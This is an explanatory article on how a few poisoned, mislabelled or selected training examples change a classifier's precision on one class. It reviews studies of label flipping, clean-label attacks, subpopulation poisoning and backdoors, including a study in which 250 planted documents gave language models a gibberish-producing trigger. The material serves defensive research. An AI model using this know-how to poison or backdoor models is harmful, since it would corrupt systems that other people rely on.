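# How a few poisoned or selected training examples can change a neural network's precision on one class

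## Class precision and the different meanings of "few"

A deep neural network classifier learns from labelled examples, usually thousands or millions of them. A handful of those examples can still change how the trained network treats one class, one kind of input, or any input that carries a particular mark. Security researchers study this effect as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants the examples, but labelling mistakes and odd sampling choices can do similar damage. The apparent size of the effect depends heavily on the measure and the denominator used.

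### How a classifier learns from batches

A classifier contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given an image, a text or a row of a table, it computes a probability for each class and picks the highest. Training usually starts from random parameters. The training program draws a small random batch of examples, say 128 out of 50,000, and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the correct labels. It then works out the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, write one such step as

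θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ(batch, θ_old)

where θ stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with the next batch. One full pass through the training set is an epoch, and training normally runs for several. Engineers often skip the random start and continue from a model that someone has already trained on a bigger dataset, which is fine-tuning.

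Although the loss on a batch is an average over its examples, one example in 50,000 doesn't necessarily have one fifty-thousandth of the influence on training. An example that the model predicts badly produces a large gradient, and one that it already predicts correctly produces a gradient near zero, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. Late in training the model gets most examples right, so much of the gradient comes from the rare, odd or mislabelled ones that it still gets wrong. The order of the batches also has an effect. When Shumailov and colleagues expand the result of an epoch in powers of the learning rate η, the first-order term is the sum of all the batch gradients, which is the same in any order, but the η² term depends on the order of the batches.

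### Precision, recall and accuracy

Researchers test a classifier by running it on inputs outside its training data and comparing its predictions with the true classes. The table below, called a confusion matrix, shows invented results for 300 photographs, with the true classes in the rows and the predicted classes in the columns.

| | Assigned to wolf | Assigned to dog | Assigned to cat | Total |
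|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Dogs | 5 | 90 | 5 | 100 |
| Cats | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100 |

Overall accuracy is the fraction of all inputs that the model classifies correctly, which here is 275 out of 300, or 91.7%. Class recall is the fraction of the inputs in a class that the model assigns to that class. It is calculated along a row, and for wolves it is 90%. Class precision is the fraction of the inputs assigned to a class that actually belong to it, and it is calculated down a column. The model labels 100 inputs "wolf" and 90 of them are wolves, so wolf precision is also 90%.

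Suppose someone adds pictures of wolves labelled "dog" to the training set, and as a result 30 of the test wolves move from the wolf column to the dog column. Wolf recall drops from 90% to 60%. Dog recall doesn't change, but dog precision drops from 90% to 69%, because only 90 of the 130 animals now in the dog column are dogs. Wolf precision can fall or rise. If nothing else changes, it falls from 90% to 86% (60 out of 70). But a model that answers "wolf" less often may well also stop mistaking those five dogs for wolves, and then wolf precision rises to 92% (60 out of 65).

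*A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) documents that last case in models trained on increasingly imbalanced data. As one of the two classes grew rarer, most of the models predicted it less often, and its recall collapsed while its precision rose.

Relabelling examples of class A as class B lowers the recall of A and the precision of B, so anyone who reports that "the class" got worse has to say which class and by which measure. In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao (2020) call the class that loses its members the victim class and the class that wrongly receives inputs the supplanter class. Their change-from-target rate is the fall in the victim's recall. Their change-to-target rate is the rise in the share of inputs from all other classes that the model assigns to the supplanter. Neither rate is precision,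 but the change-to-target rate can be used to calculate it.

### Why a rare class loses precision so easily

Write π for the class's share of all inputs, r for its recall, and f for the rate at which the model wrongly assigns other inputs to it. Correct assignments to the class then make up a share πr of all inputs, wrong ones make up (1 − π)f, and precision is

P = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive this from Bayes' theorem and point out that P depends on how common the class is, while r and f don't. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, shows that for any fixed f above zero, precision goes to zero as the class becomes vanishingly rare.

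The table shows the effect of raising f from 0.1% to 1% on 100,000 inputs, for a class with 90% recall. It covers two cases, one where the class makes up 1% of the inputs and one where it makes up 10%. Overall accuracy is calculated as if there were only two classes, this one and everything else.

| Class share π | Wrong-assignment rate f | Correctly assigned | Wrongly assigned | Precision | Overall accuracy |
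|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90.1% | 99.80% |
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 98.91% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 90 | 99.0% | 98.91% |
| 10% | 1% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% | 98.10% |

Changing how the model classifies fewer than one in a hundred of the other inputs cuts precision almost in half for the rare class and lowers the common class's precision by eight points. In the rare case, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.9 points. The drop could be smaller with more than two classes, because the model may already have been getting some of those 891 extra inputs wrong. The two middle rows have exactly the same accuracy, but their precisions are 47.6% and 99.0%.

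Perfect recall on a rare class doesn't guarantee high precision. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives an example with one positive for every hundred negatives. If a model finds every positive but also wrongly flags 1% of the negatives, half of its detections are false alarms.

None of this can change overall accuracy much. If a model starts to misclassify every member of a class and nothing else changes, accuracy falls by at most π, the class's share of the test set, and by exactly πr if the model's recall on the class was r. With a thousand equal classes, failing completely on one lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. If precision falls from P to P′ while recall stays the same, overall accuracy falls by at most πr(1/P′ − 1/P). In the example above, a model that never assigned anything to the rare class would score 99.00%,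 slightly better than the model with a recall of 90% and a precision of 47.6%.

Many standard test sets hold every class in equal numbers, which can understate how much precision falls in practice. On a balanced test set with ten classes, π is 10% for each class, and the rise in f lowers precision from 99.0% to 90.9%. If the class makes up only 1% of the inputs in deployment, the same rise lowers precision from 90.1% to 47.6%. Brabec and colleagues recommend estimating r and f as exactly as possible on whatever test set is available, then putting the real-world π into the formula.

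Measured precision is also noisy when a class is rare. Suppose the test set has 10,000 inputs, of which 100 belong to the class. An f of 0.1% then means about ten wrong assignments, and chance alone will commonly make that seven or thirteen, which moves measured precision between roughly 93% and 87%. A three-point fall in a rare class's precision after a small change to the training data may therefore be due to chance.

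Precision can also fall when the added examples are all correctly labelled. Williams writes the log odds that a model should give a class as the sum of two terms, one for the evidence in the input and one for how common the class was in training. Adding more correctly labelled examples of a class raises the second term. The model then assigns more inputs to the class, so recall rises and precision falls. In his analysis, this only shifts the threshold, and moving the threshold back undoes it. Wrong examples can do more harm by changing how the model ranks inputs by their likeness to the class. A drop in precision could come from either effect, so it helps to report recall too.

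### Four things to divide by

Jagielski and colleagues added 126 mislabelled images to a training set of 25,000 from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The resulting model misclassified 74% of the test images in one subpopulation (a group of similar inputs, usually smaller than a class), but did about as well on everything else as a model trained without the added images.

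The poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples, is about 125, which one person could make in an afternoon. The poison rate, their share of the whole training set, is 0.5%, but they equal 5% of the roughly 2,500 images in one class. Jagielski and colleagues set the size of an attack relative to the subpopulation, adding half as many poisoned examples as the group has members, the same number, or twice as many. These numbers are not small relative to the group. If a model learns about the group mostly from its members, a third of the examples it learns from have wrong labels at the mildest setting and two thirds at the strongest.

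This partly explains why a tiny poison rate can have a large effect. If the model learns little about that group from the other 24,000 or so images, they don't counteract the poison. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, accordingly describes the number of poisoned examples such an attack needs as proportional to the size of the subpopulation.

The last way to measure "few" is by the number of training steps that include poisoned images. Assuming batches of 128, a common size, an epoch takes 197 steps. If 126 poisoned images are scattered at random, a little under half of those steps include at least one. Over twelve epochs, more than a thousand steps therefore include some push in the wrong direction. If the same 126 images were all in one batch each epoch, only twelve steps would.

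In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 250 documents in the training text of language models so that a trigger phrase would make the models produce gibberish. The documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both. The researchers argue from this that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training text. In a side experiment with a different trigger, however, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. The researchers hypothesize that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but they expect this to matter little for realistic attacks, where each batch contains little poison.

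### Ways of changing the training set

The crudest method is wrong-label poisoning, or label flipping. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines it as altering the labels while leaving the data itself unchanged, but an attacker can also add new examples with false labels. According to NIST, ruining a model's overall performance this way may require poisoning a large percentage of the training set, whereas several examples with the attacker's chosen label can be enough to change the model's answer on one target.

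In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes an example's content while its label still looks right. The changes are often too slight for a person to notice, so a picture that a human would still call a dog can change how the model treats something else. *SAGE* (2026) rates these attacks as the stealthier kind, since a reviewer who checks each example against its label finds nothing wrong. They also suit the common situation where the attacker doesn't control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software then labels it. However, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels.

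A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the simplest version, the attacker pastes a small patch onto some training images and labels them all as one class, so the model learns to associate the patch with that class. An attacker can plant a backdoor using either false or correct labels.

Selection changes which examples a model trains on, or when, but every example is genuine and correctly labelled. Most selection is innocent, as when a team draws a sample, removes duplicates, or leaves out an example to measure how far the model has memorised it. Shumailov and colleagues used selection as an attack. Their attacker computes the gradient that a batch of poisoned images would have produced, then searches random batches of genuine images for one with a similar gradient and trains the model on that batch. On CIFAR-10, this planted a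 backdoor that worked on 91% (±13 points) of triggered images when the attacker had access to the model's internals, and on 68% (±19 points) without that access. Ordinary poisoned images reached 99%. The result shows that a model can learn a false rule from genuine, correctly labelled examples alone. We can infer little from it about how few examples would be enough, because this attacker controls how data is fed to the model, and someone who uploads a few pictures to the web does not.

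### One input, one group, one trigger, one class

Jagielski and colleagues classify an attack by the set of inputs it is meant to damage. They call damage inside that set target damage and damage outside it collateral damage. A targeted attack aims at a single input, an availability attack aims to degrade the model on all inputs, and subpopulation attacks fall in between. This scheme describes attackers' goals well, but target damage counts errors only among inputs that truly belong to the set. When the set is a class, it therefore measures recall rather than precision, which also depends on how many inputs from outside the class the model wrongly assigns to it.

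In the worked example, the rare class has 900 correct assignments and 99 wrong ones. An attack that makes the model wrongly assign one more chosen input to this class fully achieves its goal, but lowers precision only from 90.1% to 90.0%.

An attack on a subpopulation may do far more damage to precision, depending on which class the model assigns the group to. The 891 extra wrong assignments that cut precision to 47.6% could all come from one coherent group, less than 1% of the other inputs, that the model has learned to put in the rare class. If the model instead moves a group out of the rare class and into "everything else", precision for "everything else" barely changes. Even if the model misclassifies all 1,000 members of the rare class, that precision only falls from 99.9% to 99.0%. Jagielski and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 100 clusters, so a cluster of average size drawn from a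 single class would be a tenth of that class. With the 74% error they report, the class's recall would fall by roughly seven points at most, and overall accuracy by less than one.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the fraction of targeted test inputs on which the poisoned model gives the attacker's intended output. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) correctly separates this rate from ordinary accuracy. It studies models that read labelled examples at prediction time instead of training on them. For the backdoor, the success rate is the fraction of malicious rows with the trigger that the model calls benign, and a separate test on rows without the trigger measures ordinary accuracy. Plain label flipping has no trigger, so ordinary accuracy is the only measure.

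A success rate of 95% is therefore compatible with no change in class precision, as long as nobody sends the trigger. If 1,000 triggered inputs arrive on top of the 100,000 ordinary ones, the model puts 950 of them in the rare class and that class's precision drops to 46%, even though the model itself hasn't changed. For someone who relies on the model's answers, a fall in the precision of a whole class matters only if it shows up on ordinary inputs in their ordinary proportions.

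## Experiments that mislabel examples of one class or group

An attacker who wants a model to misclassify ordinary, unmarked inputs has to change what the model learns about a whole class or group. Researchers who have tried this mostly report recall or error rates and rarely publish a full confusion matrix, so readers usually have to estimate precision.

### Early attacks on one class

The simplest poisoned example is a copy of a genuine one with the wrong label. An attacker can often do more damage by also changing the content, but finding the best change takes a lot of computation, because the only way to judge a candidate is to train a model on it. Before 2017, researchers had searched for such changes mainly against simple two-class models. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, extended the search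 to neural networks and to more than two classes. They train a model for a limited number of steps and measure its loss on a separate set of images. Then they work backwards through the training steps to calculate how a small change to each pixel of the poisoned image would have altered that loss, adjust the pixels in the direction that raises it most, and repeat.

One experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to test an attack meant to make a model classify eights as threes. The training set held 1,000 digits, about 100 of them eights, and the attacker added up to 40 poisoned images, made from threes labelled "8" and eights labelled "3". The error rate on eights rose from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the model now classified them as threes. The model was logistic regression, which is far simpler than a deep network.

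Muñoz-González and colleagues show the confusion matrix only as a picture of differences, which isn't enough to calculate the precision of "3" exactly, but it can be estimated roughly. The test set held 5,000 digits, about 500 of them eights, so 30 percentage points of extra error means about 150 more misclassified eights. If the model had previously called 500 digits "3" and been right about 450 of them, and all 150 eights were now called "3" too, the precision of "3" would drop from 90% to 69%.

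They also trained a deep convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, and added ten poisoned images. Over five repetitions, the error rate rose slightly but not significantly. The same number of poisoned images raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while ten random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. With just three classes, a large fall in the precision of any one of them would have noticeably raised the overall error, so the network's precision on each class can't have changed much. But ten images equal only about 3% of one class, compared with about 40% in the attack on eights. The researchers call this test a proof of concept.

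Zhao and Lao later got large effects on single classes in a different setting. They took a deep network that already classified CIFAR-10 with 81% accuracy and trained it further on 1,000 images, some of them poisoned. Their poisoning percentages are shares of those 1,000 images and exclude the much larger dataset used to train the network initially.

One attack makes the network misclassify trucks but has little effect on the other classes. The attacker picks the same number of images from every class and alters all of them. In the truck images, the attacker strengthens the features the network associates with trucks, weakens those it associates with airplanes, and changes the label to "airplane". In images from the other nine classes, the attacker strengthens the features of the correct class and keeps the correct label, which helps protect those classes. With half of the 1,000 images altered,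 truck recall fell by 51 points, and no other class lost more than 5.3 points.

If the recipe is applied evenly, only about 50 of the 500 altered images have a false label, and all of them are trucks. They make up 5% of the retraining set but about half of the trucks in it. Relabelling the trucks without altering any images lowered recall by only 8 points. But when Zhao and Lao raised the learning rate tenfold, plain relabelling lowered recall by 41 points and the crafted attack lowered it by 66. A network that starts from a good solution and takes very small steps learns little from either correct or incorrect labels.

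Zhao and Lao don't report how many of the newly misclassified trucks were assigned to each class. Their test set has about 900 images per class, so a 51-point drop is about 460 trucks. If the network labelled all of these "airplane", its precision on "airplane" could be at most 66%, even if it recognised every airplane and made no other mistakes.

Zhao and Lao's other attack allows a firmer limit on precision. The attacker wants the network to call everything an airplane, so the poisoned images come from various classes and are all labeled "airplane". With 100 crafted images among 900 clean ones, the reported change-to-target rate was 31%. Zhao and Lao define this rate as a rise, but their figures start near 10%, the normal share of one class in ten, so they seem to be the total share of test images that the network called "airplane". If 31% of the images get that label and only 10% are airplanes,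 precision can't be above 32%. If the 31% is instead a rise, precision would be even lower.

That is a collapse in one class's precision, but the 100 poisoned images slightly outnumbered the genuine airplanes in the retraining set. The same number of plain mislabelled images brought the rate to only 12%, at which precision could still be as high as 83%.

Zhao and Lao also report that training a network on a single poisoned image, for up to 20 epochs, made it assign about 86% of ImageNet test images to the attacker's chosen class. The training included no clean images to counteract the poisoned one, so the result isn't evidence about what one wrong image among a thousand correct ones would do.

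### Mislabelling a group within a class

Jagielski and colleagues target groups smaller than a class, and their main attack needs no altered images. The attacker trains a model on separate data of the same kind, then sorts the examples into 100 clusters by the values in the model's last layer. The attacker picks a cluster, draws examples from it, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the victim's training set. On CIFAR-10, the attack added an average of 33 points of error in the five worst-hit groups when the researchers clustered by the last layer, compared with 19 points when they clustered by raw pixels.

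The experiments also covered groups defined by recorded attributes, which an attacker is more likely to care about. These groups were usually harder to damage. On a census dataset used to predict income, accuracy for Black women with a high-school education dropped from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker added twice as many poisoned examples as the group had members.

The table compares these experiments with the earlier ones. The results from Jagielski and colleagues are averages over the five worst-hit groups in their larger models, with as many poisoned examples as group members. The UTKFace models classify face photographs by gender, and the IMDB models classify film reviews as positive or negative. The class shares are calculated assuming classes of equal size.

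| Experiment | Poison count | Share of training set | Compared with one class | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muñoz-González and colleagues, MNIST eights, logistic regression | 40 | 3.8% | 40% | Recall of "8" down about 30 points |
| Muñoz-González and colleagues, three digits, convolutional network | 10 | 1% | 3% | No significant change |
| Zhao and Lao, CIFAR-10 trucks, VGG-9 | About 50 mislabelled, 450 altered but correctly labelled | 5% mislabelled | 50% | Truck recall down 51 points |
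| Zhao and Lao, everything to "airplane", VGG-9 | 100 | 10% | 100% or slightly more | "Airplane" precision at most 32% |
| Jagielski and colleagues, CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 181 | 0.7% | 7% | Group error up 62 points |
| Jagielski and colleagues, UTKFace, VGG-16 | 38 | 0.5% | 1% | Group error up 39 points |
| Jagielski and colleagues, IMDB, BERT | 136 | 1.1% | 2% | Group error up 13 points |

The group attacks use a much smaller share of the data but also affect the class as a whole much less. A group with 181 members among 25,000 training images should have about 72 among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, so a 62-point rise in the group's error means about 45 more misclassified images. If all 45 belong to one class of 1,000, that class's recall falls by 4.5 points. If the model assigns them all to one other class whose precision was 86%, that precision falls to about 82%. The same calculation for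 the faces and the film reviews gives a fall of less than half a point.

Those estimates exclude errors outside the group. The rate of this collateral damage is low, as Jagielski and colleagues note, at 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on UTKFace. But because it applies to nearly the whole test set, it amounts to roughly 130 extra errors outside the group on CIFAR-10, compared with about 45 inside it. On UTKFace, there are about 175 extra errors outside the group and 13 inside it. Most of the change in class precision after these attacks might therefore come from inputs that the attacker did not target. Some of that change may not come from the poison, since results also vary between training runs. In one of the smaller models, accuracy outside the group rose slightly.

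There are other reasons to treat the group figures with caution. The researchers ranked the groups by how much damage the attack had done, so chance partly determined which five ranked worst. On CIFAR-10, the worst group lost 74 points, while the average loss was 62 points for the worst five and 52 for the worst ten. Some test groups must also be very small. Among groups defined by age and race in UTKFace, the worst result was exactly 40 points at all three poison counts, as two errors among five faces would produce.

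The best-known result, 74% error from 126 poisoned images, is also inconsistent with the detailed results. There, the group with that error has an average size of 144, while the worst-hit group in a smaller network has an average size of about 127. If the attacker added one poisoned image per group member, the poison rate is still only about 0.6%.

An attacker who doesn't know which kind of network the victim uses does much less damage. When Jagielski and colleagues found the groups with a different network from the victim's, the damage on CIFAR-10 dropped to about 16 points, whether they added half as many poisoned images as the group had members or twice as many. This suggests that the poison didn't cause all of the damage, since four times as much poison should have made some difference.

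### Mislabelling a class that the model does not know

In all of these experiments, the training set also contains correctly labelled examples that compete with the poison. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) removes that competition by adding examples of a class that isn't among the model's labels and labelling them as one of the known classes. For instance, a system that controls access to a building might learn to classify a kind of person it has no category for as "staff". The attacker needs no trigger, because any natural example of the unlisted class can cause the misclassification.

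The hidden class has no label of its own, so it has no recall. Each of its members that the model puts in the target class is a false positive, which lowers the target class's precision. The triggered inputs had the same effect in the earlier example, where 950 false positives cut a rare class's precision from 90% to 46%. If the target class made up 10% of the 100,000 ordinary inputs instead of 1%, the same 950 would only lower its precision from 99% to 90%.

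An ordinary test set contains only known classes, so precision measured on it can look normal even when the attack has worked perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs neither the training data nor examples of the hidden class. They search for an artificial input that the model confidently assigns to a known class, even though the features the model computes for it resemble those of no known class. They expect such an input to be hard to find in a clean model.

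Their measure of success is the share of hidden-class test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. This share has to be compared with a clean model's, because a classifier with nine labels and no "none of these" option will assign every photograph of a cat to one of the nine, even if it never saw a cat in training. Averaged over all nine possible targets, a clean model's rate is exactly one ninth, or about 11%, but it could be much higher for a particular pair, such as cats and dogs. Only the excess over the clean model's rate for the same pair counts as damage from the poison.

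Yang and colleagues take one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 as the hidden class and relabel all 5,000 of its training images, a tenth of the training set, as the target class, which has 5,000 images of its own. They do this for all 90 ordered pairs of classes, and again for 90 pairs in a ten-class subset of another image collection, TinyImageNet. These experiments don't show whether a few examples are enough. A smaller number might well work, since the training set would have no correctly labelled images of the hidden class to counteract the mislabelled ones.

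### Checking a claim about truck sounds

A 2026 preprint on recognising vehicles by their sound reports that flipping 48 labels, 0.5% of the data, lowered truck recall by 96 points, a much larger effect. If that were right, it would be among the strongest results of this kind, so the numbers are worth checking against each other.

The 48 labels are about 26% of the truck class, so the attack is much larger than it sounds. But the result is also harder to believe, because about three quarters of the trucks still had correct labels. Zhao and Lao mislabelled about half of the trucks in their retraining set, and plain relabelling caused a drop of at most 41 points at the learning rates mentioned above. When Jagielski and colleagues mislabelled a third of a group's examples, the worst-hit group in their larger CIFAR-10 model lost 43 points. The models and data differ, so the comparison doesn't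 rule out the claim.

A bigger problem is that the accuracy figures don't fit the fall in truck recall. Given the share of trucks in this dataset, a 96-point fall in their recall should lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the preprint reports no fall. The model would have to have improved on other vehicles by enough to offset the loss almost exactly, and nothing about flipping truck labels suggests that it should. The largest setting also flips more truck labels than there are trucks in the training set. These inconsistencies make the preprint weak evidence, and even if the result is correct, it is about truck recall rather than truck precision.

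### Class size, separation and model size

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether small groups are easier to poison, using linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a single straight boundary. They generated 1,430 artificial datasets, divided each into clusters, and looked for the smallest set of poisoned points that would make the model misclassify half of a cluster's members from one class. After excluding the clusters that the clean model already got wrong, 12,317 remained. They then repeated the test on 2,736 groups from the census data.

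Neither a group's size nor the model's original accuracy on it correlated strongly with the number of poisoned points needed. How well the two classes were separated made a large difference. In an example with poorly separated classes, the hardest group shown needed poison equal to 3.5% of the training set. In a well-separated example, the groups needed from just over 5% to just under 36%. When the classes overlap, many points lie close to the boundary, so a small shift in the boundary is enough to misclassify them.

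Within well-separated data, the best predictor was what Rose and colleagues call the loss difference. They look for a model that misclassifies at least half of the group but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible, then measure how much worse its fit is than the clean model's. If the difference is small, the model can misclassify the group without getting much else wrong. If the group is surrounded by examples that the model classifies confidently, the boundary can't move past the group without misclassifying its neighbours too.

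An attack can need very different amounts of poison for groups that look almost the same to a person. Among female clerical workers in the census data, it needed poisoned points equal to 7% of the 15,682 training examples (about 1,100) for those recorded as "not in family", but only 2% (about 310) for those recorded as "unmarried". The two groups were similar in size, and the model trained without poison classified both perfectly.

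The number of poisoned points needed also depends on how good the attack is. In one illustration, Rose and colleagues needed 87 points with a well-chosen plan and 647 for the same group with a poor plan. Their figures are therefore the smallest they could find, and a better attack might need fewer.

Group size may matter more in a deep network, because it isn't limited to one straight boundary through everyone's data. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes an idealised learner that treats each group separately and gives it the most common label among its training examples. An attacker only has to mislabel more than half of the group, so the number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the group's size, however many other examples the dataset contains.

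Real networks seem to lie somewhere in between. Under a strict majority rule, adding half as many wrong examples as a group has members should have no effect, and adding twice as many should make the model misclassify the entire group. In the larger CIFAR-10 network of Jagielski and colleagues, the five worst-hit groups lost 29 points of accuracy with half as many wrong examples and 63 points with twice as many. The network lost accuracy before the wrong labels were in the majority, and it still classified part of the group correctly after they were.

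Larger models appear closer to the idealised learner. Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on image and text datasets and found that models with more parameters were significantly more vulnerable to these attacks. They argue that a larger model has more capacity to memorise a small group, including its wrong labels, without changing how it handles other examples.

Jagielski and colleagues saw the same pattern, but their experiments did not isolate the effect of network size. On CIFAR-10, average damage in the worst five groups was 33 points for a small network and 62 for a large one, but only the large one had first been trained on another dataset. On UTKFace, they kept the network the same size, and damage rose from 13 to 39 points when they retrained all 134 million parameters instead of about 8,000 in the last layer.

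The null result from 2017 suggests the opposite, since ten poisoned images harmed the convolutional network less than they harmed logistic regression. The findings may be compatible, because Muñoz-González and colleagues measured overall error, and a flexible network can fit a few odd examples without changing its predictions elsewhere. The same flexibility could make it easier to damage performance on one group without affecting the rest. The 2017 experiment was also so small that it may have missed an effect.

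Precision depends as much on the size of the class that receives the errors as on the size of the group the attacker mislabels. In the CIFAR-10 estimate above, 45 extra wrong assignments lowered the precision of a class with 1,000 test images by about four points. If the receiving class had only 100 test images, and the model had assigned 100 images to it before the attack, 86 of them correctly, the same 45 errors would lower its precision from 86% to 59%. An attacker who wanted to sharply lower the precision of a rare class would therefore mislabel a group from a common class as the rare one. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have no rare classes, so none of the experiments on them tests this.

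## Experiments aimed at a single image or a hidden trigger

An attacker who wants to damage a whole class has to counteract the correctly labelled examples of that class in the training set. An attacker who wants to change the prediction on one image faces far fewer opposing examples, because few are similar enough to that image to keep its prediction in place. With an artificial trigger there may be none, since no clean image contains the attacker's patch. The smallest poison counts in the literature come from these two kinds of attack, so they are weak evidence about a class's precision on ordinary inputs.

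### Estimating the effect of one training example

The influence of a training example is the change in a test prediction caused by including it. The direct way to measure it is to train the model twice, once with the example and once without. Doing this for thousands of examples takes too long, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. An influence function calculates how the trained parameters would move if one example counted very slightly more in the average loss, then extends that in a straight line to estimate the effect of removing the example altogether. For a training set of n examples, the estimate is

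change in test loss after removing z ≈ (1/n) · g_test · H⁻¹ · g_z

where g_z and g_test are the gradients of the loss on the training example z and on the test input. H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction.

The estimate shrinks as the training set grows because of the 1/n factor. It is large when the model fits z badly, because g_z is then large. It is also large when z pushes the parameters in a direction where H is nearly flat, so the model can move that way without doing much worse on the other training examples.

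The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is roughly true of logistic regression but not of deep networks. For logistic regression on 55,000 MNIST digits, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. For a convolutional network, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and after each removal they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again, so the test leaves out the variation between separate training runs.

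In one example, Koh and Liang trained a model on data from about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set. For one of these misclassified children, picked at random, each of the four remaining training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

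### One altered image among 1,800

Koh and Liang also used the calculation to find which small changes to a training image would most raise the loss on one test image. They took Inception v3, a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they altered one or more training images too slightly for a person to notice and retrained the last layer. Altering one training image changed the answer on 335 test images (57%), altering two changed it on 77%, and altering ten changed it on all but one.

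Each of the 591 attacks used its own altered training set, so no single model misclassified 590 images. In another experiment, altering one training image changed one model's answers on 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog. The altered image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image, which fits the formula. Koh and Liang expected such attacks to get harder as training sets grow.

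Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, raised the success rate of a single poisoned image on the same task to 100%. The layers of Inception v3 before the last one turn each image into 2,048 numbers, called its features, and the last layer draws a boundary between the classes in this feature space. They start from a real picture of, say, a dog and search for a slightly changed version whose features nearly match those of a chosen fish, which they call a feature collision. The picture still looks like a dog to a person, so the label "dog" is correct. Retraining moves the boundary to put this picture on the dog side, and the nearby fish ends up on that side too.

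They did this for 1,099 test images, each time with one poisoned image in a training set of 1,801, and succeeded every time. The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, but overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst. Of the 1,099 images, 0.2 points is about two, one of which is presumably the target. The test set contained 401 fish, so even if the worst case meant four more dogs classified as fish, the precision of "fish" would fall by only about one point.

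The boundary can probably turn so far with so few side effects because feature space has 2,048 dimensions, and ordinary images vary very little in some of them. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the perfect success rate to the last layer having more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), which lets it fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one. They note that an attacker can't generally expect 100% success.

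### Retraining the whole network

The attack is much harder when every layer can change. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small network already trained on clean data. In one example, a single poisoned frog image did not make the network misclassify an airplane. The early layers adjusted so that the poisoned image's features moved back among those of the other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed where they were.

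The next experiment used 50 poisoned images per target, which is 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and 1% of one class. Each was made from a different picture and blended with a faint copy of the target, which made it harder for the network to separate the poisoned images from the target. About 60% of the attacks succeeded in getting a bird classified as a dog. For getting an airplane classified as a frog, the success rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. The target's features moved into the other class, while the decision boundary rotated by less than a degree.

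The choice of target matters even more in later experiments. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained larger networks on CIFAR-10 from a random start and used a newer clean-label attack. With 500 altered images, or 1% of the training set, attacks on 100 airplanes succeeded 79% of the time on average, but results varied widely across the 900 combinations of airplane and wrong class. The attack succeeded in all eight training runs for 59% of the combinations and in fewer than 40% of the runs for 17% of them.

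Xu and colleagues could partly predict which target images would be harder to attack. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how consistently the models classified each test image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 airplane images the models classified correctly most consistently, and 94% of the time on the 50 they classified correctly least consistently. The 94% figure probably overstates the poison's effect, because clean models already misclassify some of those images, sometimes as the class the attacker wants.

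They also varied the amount of poison, using dogs, which are generally easy to attack.

| Poison count | Poison rate | Success on consistently classified dogs | Success on inconsistently classified dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
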